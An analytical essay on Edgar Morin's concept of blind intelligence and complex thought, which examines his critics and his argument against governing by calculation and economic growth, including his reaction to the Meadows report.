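# Edgar Morin on blind intelligence and the limits of calculating reason

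## What Morin means by blind intelligence

The French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin used the term "blind intelligence" (*intelligence aveugle*) for knowledge that isolates its objects from their surroundings and from the person observing them, and so misses whatever connects them. He had in mind trained people who have good data and sound logic but go wrong because of how they divided up their subject beforehand. He contrasted it with "complex thought" (*pensée complexe*), an attempt to tell things apart without losing the links between them.

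Morin grew up as Edgar Nahoum, the son of secular Jewish immigrants, and took the name Morin in the wartime Resistance. He joined the CNRS, the French national research institute, in 1950. He wrote about death, cinema, a small town in Brittany and an antisemitic rumour in Orléans, and spent about thirty years on *La Méthode* (1977–2004), six volumes on how people acquire knowledge (CNRS News, *The long intellectual journey of Edgar Morin*, 2021). He died at 104, on 29 May 2026 according to CNRS Le Journal. His wife announced his death, as Dawn reported in *France's intellectual 'grandfather' Edgar Morin dies at 104* (2026).

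Morin's main text on blind intelligence is only ten pages long. He first presented it at a 1984 Council of Europe colloquium on George Orwell, then made it the opening chapter of *Introduction à la pensée complexe* (Morin, 1990). The rest of the book also consists of earlier pieces, including articles for a management magazine. A collaborator, Françoise Bianchi, helped him select and revise these pieces. In *Contre l'intelligence aveugle*, a review of the paperback reissue, Dagorn (2005) warned readers that the book is not a textbook, and complained that complex thought is something of a catch-all and very prone to stringing together truisms. The chapter reads like a talk. It moves quickly and makes claims in a sentence that would take a book to demonstrate. Morin softens some of its boldest wording elsewhere in the volume.

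### Error in the organisation of knowledge

Morin starts from the paradox that knowledge has grown enormously, yet error, ignorance and blindness have grown along with it. He finds the deepest cause of error in the way people organise what they know into theories and ideologies, rather than in false perception or incoherent reasoning, which people usually blame. He adds that the development of science brings a new ignorance, and that a degraded use of reason brings a new blindness. He links the gravest threats to humanity, such as thermonuclear weapons and ecological disruption, to the uncontrolled progress of knowledge. He claims that all these problems come from a single "mutilating" way of organising knowledge, which cannot grasp the complexity of reality.

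Morin's argument begins with how people come to know anything. They select some data as significant and reject the rest, separate some things and join others, rank the main above the secondary, and arrange the whole around a core of master notions. Knowledge requires these operations, and there is nothing wrong with them. Morin holds that principles people follow without being aware of them, and not logic alone, determine which data are significant and which notions are central. He calls such a principle a paradigm.

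Later in the book Morin defines "paradigm" more tightly, and he sets his definition apart from the "hesitant" one of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the word famous. For Morin, a paradigm is a type of logical relation between master notions: inclusion, conjunction, disjunction or exclusion. If one researcher takes "mind" and "brain" to exclude each other and another takes them to belong together, they will draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if neither reasons badly. Morin therefore ranks errors of organisation as the deepest. A better observation can correct a false one, and a careful reader can spot a contradiction, but a paradigm affects which observations people admit.

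One of Morin's two examples is the change from Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, to Copernicus's, which put the sun there. According to Morin, defenders of the old system dismissed the data they could not explain as insignificant, while their opponents based the new system on those data. The new system had the same planets and often used the old calculations, but swapping the positions of the earth and the sun changed the whole picture of the world. So two people can share most of their facts and calculations and still disagree about what they are looking at. The example gives weaker support to the idea that evidence cannot overturn a paradigm, because Morin names none of the unexplained data and says that opponents of the old system used them to build the new one.

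Morin's other example is the Gulag, the prison camp system of the Soviet Union, which still existed when he spoke in 1984. People on the left had argued about the camps for decades. Someone could admit that the camps were real but treat them as a secondary and temporary evil, brought about by capitalist encirclement and the early difficulties of building socialism. Someone else could treat them as the core of the system, which revealed its totalitarian essence. Morin rejects both as starting points. He argues that equating the USSR with the Gulag *a priori* reduces the country to its camps, while separating them *a priori* treats Soviet socialism and the camps as unrelated. Thephrase *a priori* matters here, I think more than the rest of the passage suggests, because a historian who concludes after long study that the camps were central has not made the mistake Morin describes.

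Morin uses the example of the USSR to point out two errors, but he does not say what a better account of the USSR would contain.

Morin knew the subject from his own time as a Communist. Daily Tribune's *Edgar Morin, France's intellectual grandfather, dies at 104* (2026) lists his initial post-war support for Stalin as one of two major errors of judgement that he later conceded. The Communist Party expelled him in the early 1950s, according to the French Ministère de la Culture, and in *Autocritique* (1959) he explored why he had deluded himself for six years as a member. Surprisingly, then, he writes in the chapter that the nature of the USSR is hard to think about because we lack the means to conceive its complexity, and not because prejudices, passions or interests are at play. His example doesn't rule those motives out. A party member has an obvious interest in treating the camps as peripheral,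 and elsewhere in the book Morin himself describes an unconscious tendency to notice what favours our ideas and overlook what does not. It seems likelier that such motives and the lack of conceptual means work together. People's loyalties would push them towards one arrangement of the facts, which they would then take for plain description.

### Disjunction, reduction and abstraction

Morin's "paradigm of simplification" is the joint rule of disjunction, reduction and abstraction over Western thought.

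Disjunction means treating things that can be told apart as if they were unconnected. Morin says that thought must distinguish things without isolating them. His example is the human being, who is both biological and cultural. Biology departments study the brain as an organ, while departments of human and social science study the mind as a psychological function. Using different words and methods only distinguishes the brain from the mind, but it becomes disjunction when the people on either side forget that neither exists without the other. Dagorn compares disjunction to taking an engine apart and studying the pieces one by one, though this is a mistake only if one takes the separate parts for the engine.

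Reduction means explaining a whole entirely by its simpler parts or by a simpler level, such as explaining living things by physics alone or human beings by biology alone. Morin also uses the word more loosely, for forcing diverse things under a single principle. Dagorn mentions a parody by the Italian historian Carlo Cipolla in which pepper explains the whole of the Middle Ages, from long-distance trade to the crusades and courtly love. A historian who gives pepper some part in medieval trade is not being reductive, because the mistake is to claim that it explains everything.

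Morin pays less attention to abstraction. In a later chapter he builds the paradigm out of disjunction and reduction only, and at one point in the first chapter he writes "unidimensionalisation" where one would expect "abstraction". That word is probably the best guide to what he means by abstraction, which is keeping one dimension of a thing and dropping the others. For example, an economist may treat the economy as a separate reality, although there are needs, desires and passions behind money, and crowds panic on Wall Street. Measurement and formalisation, which Morin also criticises separately, have a similar effect.

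In Morin's account, disjunction first cut physics, biology and the science of man off from one another. The only remedy scholars found was reduction, which joined the fields by reducing the more complex to the simpler. Hyperspecialisation, the splitting of research into ever narrower fields, then added to the fragmentation and led people to mistake an arbitrary cut through reality for reality itself. An ideal of hidden order encouraged them. In a 2005 lecture at Cerisy-la-Salle, Morin (2006) said that classical science treated complexity as a surface appearance and looked behind it for the order it took to be the authentic reality of the universe.

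Blind intelligence is the result of this history. Researchers study objects apart from their environment and leave themselves out of the observation, and the most important realities go unstudied because they fall between disciplines. Morin's example is the human being. He complains that the human sciences no longer need the notion of man, and that "blind pedants" conclude that man is an illusion. He adds that the media produce low-grade cretinisation while the university produces the high-grade kind.

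Scholars can specialise without separating their subject from the rest of reality. Dagorn observes that some contemporary researchers no longer think of their discipline as a slice of reality. He quotes the geographer Jacques Lévy, who holds that every social science is interested in all phenomena but studies them from its own angle, which in geography is space. Dagorn gives Morin part of the credit for this change and thinks it explains why Morin's ideas can now seem banal. The change also means that Morin's criticism applies only to specialists who forget that they have separated their subject from the rest. How many do so is an empirical question, and Morin gives no evidence on it in his ten-page talk.

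### Is Descartes to blame?

Morin writes that Descartes formulated the master paradigm of the West. Descartes separated the thinking subject (*ego cogitans*) from the extended thing (*res extensa*) and made "clear and distinct" ideas the principle of truth. Morin thinks this separation also divided philosophy, which kept inner reflection, from science, which took the measurable world. Science thereby lost the ability to reflect on itself.

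Morin concedes that the paradigm made very great progress possible in science and philosophy, and that its worst effects began to show only in the twentieth century. He credits the physicists' obsession with one great law of the universe for the discovery of the laws of gravitation, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. He also thinks the obsession undermined itself. Physicists looking for the elementary brick of the universe went from the molecule to the atom, the particle and the quark, and ended with something blurred that they could not isolate. In a footnote, Morin cites the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, who held that nothing is simple, only simplified. He calls scientific simplification necessary for bringing out properties and laws, so he cannot mean that it was a mistake from the start.

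Descartes is a weak candidate for the cause of modern blindness, though. By Morin's own standard, telling mind from matter is only a distinction. Disjunction would mean treating them as unconnected, and the chapter quotes no passage in which Descartes does so. Dagorn dates the paradigm in the sciences from the Renaissance, before Descartes was writing. Morin also partly withdraws the charge when he says later that a paradigm is fundamentally the product of a whole cultural and historical development, even if someone like Descartes formulates it. In the same book he says that Descartes and Newton still needed God to explain the world as a perfect machine, and that Laplace, the French astronomer and mathematician, did not. He also says that the industrial organisation of labour now shapes science.

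Descartes serves better as a symbol of the problem than as its cause. Morin's description of present-day knowledge does not depend on who started the problem, so it loses little without Descartes. The cause matters more for the remedy the chapter calls for, a radical *prise de conscience*, or coming to awareness. If the cause lies largely in departments, careers and the division of labour, becoming aware of a seventeenth-century idea will not change much by itself.

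### From mutilating thought to mutilating action

Morin thought these problems also mattered outside scholarship. He says that a one-dimensional view of human affairs cuts into flesh and sheds blood, and that mutilating thought leads "necessarily" to mutilating action.

"Necessarily" is too strong, and other pages of the book support a weaker claim. In a chapter on action, Morin says that a simplified, linear view has "every chance" of being mutilating. His example is a policy of relying entirely on oil, which took account of price but ignored the exhaustion of reserves and the producing countries' move towards independence. The experts had left history, geography, politics and religion out of their analysis, and they suffered the consequences. But the same chapter also describes what he calls the ecology of action, meaning that any action enters a web of interactions and may turn out contrary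 to the intention behind it. This implies that a crude plan can end well, just as a good one can end badly. He also grants that fixed routines are enough in a stable environment, as on an ordinary drive to work, and that simple thinking solves simple problems.

If a simplification counts as mutilating only when it does harm, the claim that mutilating thought necessarily does harm is true by definition and therefore uninformative. But if disjunction and reduction make a thought mutilating whatever its results, the successes of physics count against the claim. The claim holds up only as one about likelihood. When a decision affects people and its planners left out things that bear on the result, somebody will often get hurt. This weaker claim can be checked case by case, unlike the claim of necessity, and Morin comes close to it when he writes that the less mutilating a thought is, the less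 it will mutilate human beings.

### Morin and the critics of reason

Dagorn reads Morin as criticising one way of organising knowledge rather than reason itself, though a reader could easily take Morin for an enemy of reason. Dagorn thinks the chapter's first lines echo *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, the 1940s book in which the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer asked how enlightenment had turned into its opposite. As Dagorn quotes them, they concluded that reason is totalitarian. The later German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called their pessimism about reason unbridled. On Dagorn's reading, Morin draws the opposite conclusion. He reasons that if the errors come from one way of organising knowledge, people can become aware of it and organise knowledge differently.

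The book supports this. Morin blames a degraded *use* of reason, calls himself rational, and describes reason as our only reliable instrument of knowledge, provided that it criticises itself. He also defends science as an adventure that has led to discoveries reflection alone could never have made. But "exactly the opposite" overstates his disagreement with Horkheimer and Adorno. Morin says that everything they wrote about reason should be kept in mind, and he adopts Adorno's line that the totality is the non-truth. He agrees that reason can destroy itself from within, through what he calls rationalisation, which encloses reality in a coherent but partial system of ideas. He disagrees with them in thinking that reason can also provide the cure.

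## Complex thought as the alternative

Morin proposes complex thought as the remedy, a way of thinking that distinguishes things without separating them and connects them without reducing one to another. He traces the word "complex" to the Latin *complexus*, "what is woven together". In *Introduction à la pensée complexe*, he calls complexity a problem word, not a solution word. Someone who calls an economy complex has said only that no single law or master idea sums it up, and still has to find out how its parts fit together.

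In practice this means going back and forth between the parts and the whole. Morin (2006), in *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, the English version of his Cerisy lecture, gives the example of a translator who meets an unfamiliar word. The dictionary lists several meanings. The translator uses the sentence to choose one and the whole text to interpret the sentence, but also has to understand the words to understand the text. The translator goes back and forth until the meaning becomes clear. Morin thinks people should study living things and societies in a similar way. He cites the primatologist Jane Goodall, who from 1960 watched chimpanzees where they lived and gradually recognized personalities, friendships and rivalries that researchers had missed in caged animals.

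In his foreword, Morin rejects two misreadings of complex thought. The first is that complexity abolishes simplicity. Morin says complex thought takes in as much order, clarity and precision as it can, and rejects only the blindness that comes from mistaking a simplification for reality. The second is that complex thought promises complete knowledge. Morin takes it as an axiom that omniscience is impossible, even in theory. He is partly to blame for this second misreading, since he also writes that at the limit everything is interdependent, and that the desire for complexity includes a desire for completeness. He describes a tension in himself, "either moving or ridiculous", between the urge to piece scattered knowledge together and a counter-movement that undoes the result. A researcher who accepts all this still can't follow every link, and Morin gives no rule for choosing among them.

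### Three principles

Morin offers three principles for thinking about complex things. The first, which he calls "dialogic", joins two logics that both oppose and need each other. His example is the living organism. DNA is stable and can reproduce itself, so it can carry a hereditary memory. Proteins keep breaking down, and the organism keeps rebuilding them from the messages in its DNA. DNA secures reproduction across generations, while proteins allow an individual to live in the present, in contact with its surroundings. The two logics can also conflict, as when a mammal eats its young to survive. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, in *Biography Edgar Morin*, quote a stricter definition from the third volume of *La Méthode*, under which the opposed elements must be "together necessary" for an organised phenomenon to exist, function and develop. That condition is useful because it excludes most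 pairs of opposites.

The principle of recursion concerns products that produce their own producers. Individuals produce a society through their interactions, and the society gives them the language and culture they need to be human individuals. This goes further than ordinary feedback. In a heating system, which Morin also discusses, the room's temperature switches the boiler on and off, but the room does not make the boiler. The circularity of recursion is harmless because each turn takes time. Children learn a language from people who already speak it, then alter it a little and pass it on.

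Morin takes the "hologrammatic" principle from the hologram, in which the smallest point of the image contains nearly all the information about the object. He says that each cell of an organism likewise contains all of the organism's genetic information. He extends the idea to society, which enters a child through the first family prohibitions and later through school and language. But "the whole is in the part" holds only in a limited sense. A skin cell contains the organism's genome but not the organism, and Morin himself says in the Cerisy lecture that only a small part of that genome is active in any one cell. He also grants that nobody possesses all of a society's knowledge. The social version therefore claims only that people carry the imprint of their society, which is true but much looser than the claim about cells.

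Morin holds that when someone reaches a contradiction by empirical and rational means, they have reached a deep layer of reality that cannot be translated into our logic. In the classical view, a contradiction is a sign of error. He credits the physicist Niels Bohr with making us accept, at least until somebody can go further, that matter behaves as both wave and particle.

Morin's examples from life and society don't require any statement to be both true and false. DNA and proteins, for instance, can work against each other without contradiction. In the Cerisy lecture, Morin says that Spinoza is both Jewish and non-Jewish, and that this reveals the limit of the principle of the excluded middle. But the formula he gives, that A cannot be both A and not A, is the law of non-contradiction, and Spinoza doesn't break it. He was Jewish by birth, but his community expelled him, so he was Jewish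 in one respect and not in another. Morin knew that allowing contradictions invites abuse, and warned in *Science avec conscience* (Morin, 1990) that dialectic has served as a cover for intellectual conjuring far more than it has produced complex thought. He does not explain how to tell a contradiction that reveals something from one that results from confused thinking.

### Reason, rationality and rationalisation

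In the third chapter of the *Introduction*, Morin distinguishes reason, rationality and rationalisation, which people often confuse. Reason is the will to have a coherent view of things. Rationality is a continuing dialogue between the mind, which builds logical structures, and a world that resists them. When a structure does not fit the world, a rational person admits that the structure is inadequate. Rationalisation, a word Morin borrows from Freud and psychiatry, also begins with the wish for coherence, but a person who rationalises protects the system by forgetting or explaining away whatever contradicts it.

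Morin's clearest example is paranoia. A man notices someone looking at him oddly and suspects a spy. He begins to stare at people, they stare back, and he thinks he sees more and more spies. His reasoning is consistent and his evidence keeps growing, but his own behaviour produces that evidence. Morin calls this kind of error a delirium of absolute coherence, which is much harder to notice than incoherent babble.

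Learned people make the same mistake. Eighteenth-century philosophers explained religion as an invention of priests to deceive the people, and so missed how deep myth runs in human beings. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl saw so-called primitive peoples as childish and irrational. Morin prefers to ask, as Wittgenstein did while reading *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer's study of magic, how people who spend their time on spells still remember to make real arrows. These people combined magic with a great deal of practical rationality, and Morin thinks modern societies have their own mixture of the two.

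Morin therefore presents his critique as a defence of reason. The philosophers misunderstood myth in the name of reason, but it took further developments of reason to correct them. Morin wants to stop people from deifying reason so that it can go on correcting itself. Gosselin (2022), in *La ciencia según Edgar Morin y la desacralización de la razón*, speaks of "desacralising" reason and treats "closed reason" as a central concept of *La Méthode*. Morin also allows that the correction may come from people hostile to rationalism. He cites the religious thinker Kierkegaard, who remarked that Hegel knew everything about the universe but had forgotten who he himself was.

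The distinction between rationality and rationalisation is persuasive, but it is easier to apply to past thinkers than to oneself. Morin says that there is no clear border between the two, and that nothing warns people when they cross it. His remedy is self-criticism and recourse to experience. People who follow this advice must be able to say what experience would count against their ideas, which is difficult to do for complex thought itself.

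### Restricted and general complexity

By the time of the Cerisy lecture, scientists had been studying "complex systems" for decades. Morin credits the breakthrough to the Santa Fe Institute, founded in the United States in 1984, where the term came to mean dynamical systems with very many interactions and feedbacks, whose behaviour is hard to predict and control. He calls this work "restricted complexity" and includes chaos theory and the study of fractals in it. He grants that it brought important advances in formal modelling and helped disciplines work together, but objects that it leaves the classical idea of knowledge in place. He says researchers who look for "laws of complexity" hitch complexity like a wagon behind the locomotive that produces laws.

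"General complexity" is a change in how people organise all knowledge, including what they know as citizens. Morin wants to replace reduction with an account of how parts and wholes depend on each other. He says a whole is more than the sum of its parts, since water has properties that hydrogen and oxygen lack when separate, but also less, because organisation suppresses some of what the parts could do. Laws and police, for instance, inhibit some individual liberties. He wants to replace disjunction with distinctions that still show how the things distinguished are related, and universal determinism with the study of how order, disorder and organisation are related.

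Morin says that general complexity includes the restricted kind, while the scientists who practise the restricted kind dismiss his as "pure chattering, pure philosophy". The two are more independent than he suggests, because a researcher can build a good model of traffic or epidemics without accepting anything he says about paradigms. His philosophy does make a modest contribution by giving modellers a reason to ask what their models leave out, including themselves.

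Morin also stretches the word "complex". In the English text he says that any system is complex by its very nature, but in the French, Morin (2005), *Complexité restreinte, complexité générale*, he says that every system is complex "or may be understood" as complex. This qualification matters because if everything is complex, we learn nothing about something by calling it complex. In *Science avec conscience*, Morin himself says that the worst simplification would be to keep repeating that everything is complex.

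### Science has to simplify

Morin agrees with the obvious objection that science works by leaving things out. A physicist who had to consider everything about a falling stone would never have found a law of motion. Morin relies on Bachelard's remark that nothing is simple, only simplified, which he takes to mean that scientists construct their object by extracting it from its complex surroundings and putting it in experimental situations that are not complex. In the French lecture, he credits Bachelard with raising an ideal of complexity in science as early as 1934. Morin accepts reduction when scientists are aware that they are reducing, but rejects the "arrogant" kind, in which they claim to possess the simple truth behind appearances.

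Morin adds that successful reductions tend to reintroduce complexity. Molecular biology seemed a victory for reductionists because it showed that living things contain no special living matter. But biologists had to use ideas such as machine, information and programme, which were not part of the plan to reduce biology to chemistry. Morin also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's point that anyone who reduces life to chemistry needs the history of the cosmos to explain where the atoms came from.

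The objection therefore fails against Morin's considered view, though it applies to some of his rhetoric, as he came to admit. Replying to a group of specialists who had questioned him, he conceded that the "classical science" he attacked was an ideal type. He had neglected to show that science advanced because it was complex in practice, with theory and observation, imagination and verification continually checking one another. He said he had sinned by simplification. The admission is to his credit, but it removes much of the contrast between the old science and the new thought. If good scientists already work this way, complex thought is more a description of their practice and a warning against lapses from it than a replacement for it.

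### René Thom's attack on chance

René Thom, a French mathematician and Fields medallist known for catastrophe theory, the study of sudden changes of form, made the sharpest attack in 1980. Crapanzano (2018), in *Lo 'scalpo' di Laplace e la 'diserzione' della complessità*, reconstructs the quarrel and sides with Thom's opponents. In a *Le Débat* article whose title translates as "Stop chance, silence noise", Thom attacked Morin's *La Méthode* along with books by the biologists Jacques Monod and Henri Atlan and by the chemist Ilya Prigogine with the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. He called these books French popular epistemology and said they all "outrageously" glorified chance, noise and fluctuation, and made randomness responsible for the organisation of the world.

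In Thom's view of explanation, chance is an empty, negative concept. Researchers who say that something happened by chance are reporting that they have not found the cause, and he thought scientists should treat this as a limit of present instruments and keep looking. He admitted that science cannot settle whether the world is deterministic, but he thought philosophers had a duty to be optimistic and to believe that nothing is unknowable in advance. He considered giving up that hope a form of desertion. Crapanzano replies that Thom's determinism is itself a metaphysical choice. This is a fair objection, but it does not affect Thom's practical advice to keep looking.

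Prigogine and Morin both answered in the November–December issue. Morin called his article "Beyond determinism: the dialogue of order and disorder", which fits the position he took elsewhere. In the *Introduction*, he answers other critics by saying chance is always indispensable but is never alone and does not explain everything. A random event has to meet something with the potential to organise itself. He puts order, disorder, interaction and organisation together and gives none priority. His example is a liquid in a dish heated from below. At a certain temperature, the agitation settles into a regular pattern of hexagonal cells instead of merely increasing. The disordered motion, the dish and the steady supply of heat all contribute to the pattern.

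This answers the charge that Morin explains the world by chance. Thom had some excuse for the charge, since Morin admits that his wish to dethrone order in the 1970s may have looked like a preference for disorder, and that he had probably underestimated the need for constraints. The two men were also closer on determinism than their insults suggest. Morin says in the Cerisy lecture that chaos theory preserves determinism in principle but makes it useless for prediction, because nobody can know the starting conditions completely. They still disagreed about whether disorder belongs to the world or to our ignorance of it, and Morin is inconsistent on this. The *Introduction* first places disorder in the physical universe, but later accepts complexity as a principle for thinking about the world, not as a revelation of its essence.

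Thom also asked what anyone gains by wrapping the skeleton of determinism in statistical fat. Crapanzano reports a good reply from Prigogine and Stengers, who pointed out that classical physics cannot in practice predict the throw of a die, while statistics gives each face one chance in six. Morin was less well placed to make this argument, even though he was accused of worshipping chance. The mathematician Didier Dacunha-Castelle (2011), in *Les intuitions logiques d'Edgar Morin*, finds that probability theory has only a small place in *La Méthode*, and that Morin does not bring out that noise and variability are probabilistic concepts. He calls this "very French" for the years 1960–1985, when the theory had little recognition in France.

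### Metaphors without a method?

The Argentine anthropologist Carlos Reynoso called his book on Morin *Modelos o metáforas* ("models or metaphors"). The title implies that Morin offers metaphors rather than models, which is the hardest charge for him to answer. A metaphor may suggest where to look, but unlike a model, it doesn't give results that one can check.

Morin replies that he knows his metaphors are metaphors, and that science advances by moving concepts from one field to another. "Work" came into physics from human labour, and "information" travelled from the telephone to physics and then to biology. The history is right, but physicists gave "work" an exact definition, as force acting over a distance, and could then calculate with it. Morin gives the hologram no such definition when he moves it into sociology.

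Morin also does not always mark his metaphors. He writes that Gödel's theorem opens an irreparable breach in every axiomatic system, and uses it to argue that theories in general are open. The theorem applies only to consistent formal systems whose axioms can be checked mechanically and that can express enough arithmetic, so it gives no direct support to a claim about theories of society. He also says that Alain Aspect's experiments show particles communicating at infinite speed. The experiments rule out a class of local explanations for the correlations between entangled particles, but nobody can use those correlations to send a message.

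On method, Morin partly accepts the charge. In *Science avec conscience* he defines method as the thinking activity of the subject, which always involves art and strategy, rather than as a procedure. Unlike a programme, whose steps are fixed beforehand, a strategy changes as information comes in. At Cerisy he called it an error to look to complexity for a method that one can apply automatically to anything, and instead offered the motto "help yourself and the complexity will help you". *Science avec conscience* does supply something closer to a checklist, ten "commandments of complexity" that remind researchers to consider, among other things, time, the observer's part in the observation and the object's relation to its environment. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, who write about him with sympathy, likewise describe the six-volume *La Méthode* as proposing a series of principles.

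A checklist can be valuable even if it cannot do the research, but the lack of a test is a more serious problem. A physical theory of convection gives the conditions under which the hexagonal cells will appear, and an experiment can show it to be wrong. The dialogic of order and disorder fits the liquid whether the cells appear or not. Morin does revise his views under criticism, and he largely dropped the term "negentropy", a measure of order borrowed from information theory, when he no longer found it useful. But he offers no way for two people who both think complexly but disagree to find out which of them is right.

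Morin's best evidence that connecting knowledge is useful comes from fields other than his own. In the Cerisy lecture, he points to the earth sciences, which from the 1960s brought geology, seismology, volcanology and meteorology together in a picture of the earth as one complex physical system. He also points to ecology, which combines physical and biological knowledge and later drew on the social sciences. Both examples strongly support his case against closed disciplines, but researchers in those fields also needed measurements and models that could fail, and his three principles contain no equivalent.

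## The argument against the rule of calculation and quantity

Morin turned his complaint about abstraction into a political argument in *Une politique de civilisation* (1997), written with the political philosopher Sami Naïr. The title names a programme for putting quality of life and solidarity before quantitative growth. In the Italian edition, *Una politica di civiltà*, Morin and Naïr (1999) present two ways of reasoning that may or may not fit together. Each man signs his own chapters, and the passages on quantity come from one of Morin's. He returned to his part of the programme in *Pour une politique de civilisation* (2002), published under his name alone. He had already set out its main lines in 1997, when he divided his proposals into solidarity, quality of life and a return to roots.

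Morin first criticized his own side, the socialists. He thought they had lost the picture of the world that Marx had given them, and that their leaders had replaced it with management. These leaders surrounded themselves with technocrats and "econocrats" and let opinion polls guide them. Politics, he wrote, was dissolving into administration, expertise, economics and "quantifying thought", by which he meant polls and statistics. Politicians who worked this way could no longer understand people's suffering, anxiety and solitude, or the needs that nobody can quantify.

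With some steps filled in from his other writings, the argument runs as follows:

1. Calculation can deal only with what somebody has already put into numbers.
2. Nobody can put suffering, anguish, loneliness and many other needs into numbers.
3. A government that steers by polls, statistics and economic expertise therefore misses them.
4. Such a government takes economic growth for well-being.

Morin never sets the steps out in order, and he states some of them more carefully than others.

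### Calculation and mathematics

In the *Introduction*, Morin accepts that science owes its rigour to measurement and calculation, but objects that scientists increasingly treated formulas and equations as the only realities and lost sight of the beings they had started from. He later made a similar complaint about the "North", by which he meant a way of thinking more than a region, and which he saw as dominated by technique, economics, calculation, profitability and efficiency. He added that people should look at these notions critically but not reject them.

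Morin's argument therefore depends mostly on the word "hegemony". A nurse has to calculate a dose, and the patient is better off if she does it exactly. Calculation becomes a problem when the hospital also judges her by how many minutes she spends with each patient, as if talking with a frightened person were a delay. Morin complains in particular about timed, standardised work, which he thinks spread from factories to offices, schools and leisure.

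Morin does not extend this criticism to mathematics, which he values as a form of thought that has calculation as one of its tools. He remarks that even someone devoted to the most rational calculation has a passion for mathematics. A mathematician has to decide which problem is worth posing and which relations matter before computing anything, whereas an official can add up a budget without asking such questions. Because he distinguishes mathematics from calculation, Morin can answer the charge that he is hostile to exact thinking. But he also cannot blame a bad decision on numbers as such, because a person who chose the numbers thoughtfully would have been doing what he recommends.

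### Counting loneliness

Calculation deals only with quantified things, which is close to a truism. If a ministry describes a housing estate by its rents, floor areas and travel times, no operation on those figures will show whether the neighbours talk to each other. The important decision came earlier, when somebody chose what to record. This fits Morin's general view that the deepest errors lie in how people organise their data, and it makes calculation itself seem largely not at fault.

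Morin's claim about suffering and loneliness is less clear. In the Italian text, "unquantifiable" can describe the whole list of sufferings, anxieties, solitudes and needs, or only the needs. Elsewhere he says more directly that thought based essentially on calculation is blind to joy, suffering and unhappiness.

If Morin means that no number can convey what it is like to be lonely, he is right. But we can still count how many old people live alone and how often they have visitors. Doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and they learn something when a rating falls from 7 to 3 after treatment. These ratings are useful even though they give only partial information. An 8 is not twice as much pain as a 4, and two patients who both answer 7 may not feel the same thing.

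Morin relies on such information himself. In the same chapter he protests that Europe destroys surplus food while hunger strikes a quarter of humanity. The fraction doesn't convey what hunger feels like, but the protest would be much weaker without it. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Edgard Morin, sociologue et philosophe* (2007), the minutes of his hearing before French members of parliament on 11 October 2007, contains another example. There he supports his claim that material abundance does not make people happy by citing sociological research and the scale of French tranquilliser use. These are quantitative indicators of the kind of distress that he says quantifying thought cannot grasp.

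The tranquilliser example also shows why Morin had reason to be wary. High consumption may mean that many people are unhappy, that French doctors prescribe pills readily, or both. A statistic can raise this question but be a poor guide to the answer, so somebody has to talk to patients and doctors to find out.

Governments that rely on numbers will miss suffering only if nobody has counted any sign of it and no other news of it reaches them. Polls, statistics and expertise miss different things, though Morin groups them together as if they all missed the same ones. A national income table doesn't record loneliness, but a pollster can ask people whether they feel lonely. Ministers also hear from unions, local councillors, journalists and members of the public who write to complain. Morin must therefore mean that numbers have come to outweigh these other sources, which is plausible of some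 governments. But that is an empirical claim, and he asserts it in the 1997 chapter without examining a particular decision.

### Growth as an idol

At the hearing Morin spoke of a "logic of the quantitative" that leads people to believe everything can be expressed in figures. He thought this explained the success of growth, which people had made an idol. He argued that the belief that more production will solve our problems keeps us from seeing that the problem is the quality of life and of products. He preferred a farm chicken to one raised on hormones, and complained that manufacturers limit the life of cars and household appliances so that customers will replace them.

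An economy's output is a poor measure of how well people live. If a washing machine breaks after five years instead of fifteen, the owner buys a new one, which counts as production, although she only wanted clean clothes. Traffic jams also add to output because drivers buy more petrol. Economists know this without reading Morin, but even a government that knows it can still be judged by the growth rate at every election.

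Morin overstates the evidence on happiness. *La política de civilización no debe estar hipnotizada por el crecimiento* (Morin, 2008) gives, in Spanish, his online chat with readers of *Le Monde* at the start of January 2008. In it he says that wherever part of a population has received material goods, these have not brought real psychological and moral well-being. That would include people who got running water for the first time. His more careful claim, that abundance is not *enough* for happiness, is the one worth defending. Elsewhere he also grants that for people who lack the necessities, "more" has to go together with "better".

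Overlooking people's suffering also doesn't by itself explain why governments pursue growth. Ministers who overlooked loneliness might have put military strength or a balanced budget above all else, and they may want growth without confusing it with well-being. Patrick Ollier, who chaired the hearing, gave the ordinary reason for wanting it. If France revised its idea of growth while China, India, Brazil and Russia kept theirs, he said, it would risk its jobs and hand those countries economic domination. Morin answered that after some Chinese toys proved dangerous, consumers and authorities abroad had made China change how it produced them. This reply is weak because a country can refuse unsafe imports much more easily than it can persuade its competitors to want less growth.

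### The Meadows report

The hardest case for Morin is one he raised himself, the Meadows report, which he told members of parliament had opened his eyes to ecology. The Club of Rome, an international circle of experts, commissioned the report, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), from a team led by Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was a work of calculation throughout. According to Altronovecento's *Stiamo entrando in un periodo di esplosione di crisi* (2022), the team used computing to produce the first model showing that exponential growth of population and the economy was incompatible with the earth's limited resources.

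An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years and is about 19 times as large after a century. If its use of a finite resource grows at the same rate, a supply twice as large would last at most about 23 years longer. The team's model linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, so that a change in one affected the others. According to the summary in Meadows's *Dernières limites*, the team concluded that continued growth would lead to a crash during the twenty-first century, with a sudden fall in available resources, worse living conditions and a collapse in population. Meadows himself adds that there is still enough for everyone to live decently if people make the necessary changes.

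Morin complained that the report only appeared exact. The complaint is reasonable, since a computer draws as sharp a curve from guesses as from measurements, and in 1972 nobody knew how much of each resource was left or what engineers would invent. But he did not consider the report worthless. In June 1972 he published "L'An I de l'ère écologique" ("Year I of the ecological era") in a special issue of *Le Nouvel Observateur*. According to the magazine's successor, *L'Obs*, many economists attacked the report's method and conclusions, some vehemently, yet began to work seriously on natural resources, as Robert Solow did, or on climate, as William Nordhaus did.

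The report was probably one of several influences that changed Morin's mind. He had met ecologists in Berkeley in 1970 and remembered an article there on the death of the ocean. But he admitted that when an administrator in California asked him about holding a conference on pollution, he had not seen why it mattered. Despite being a sociologist with a lifelong suspicion of narrow specialists, he had missed the problem, and a computer model helped him see it.

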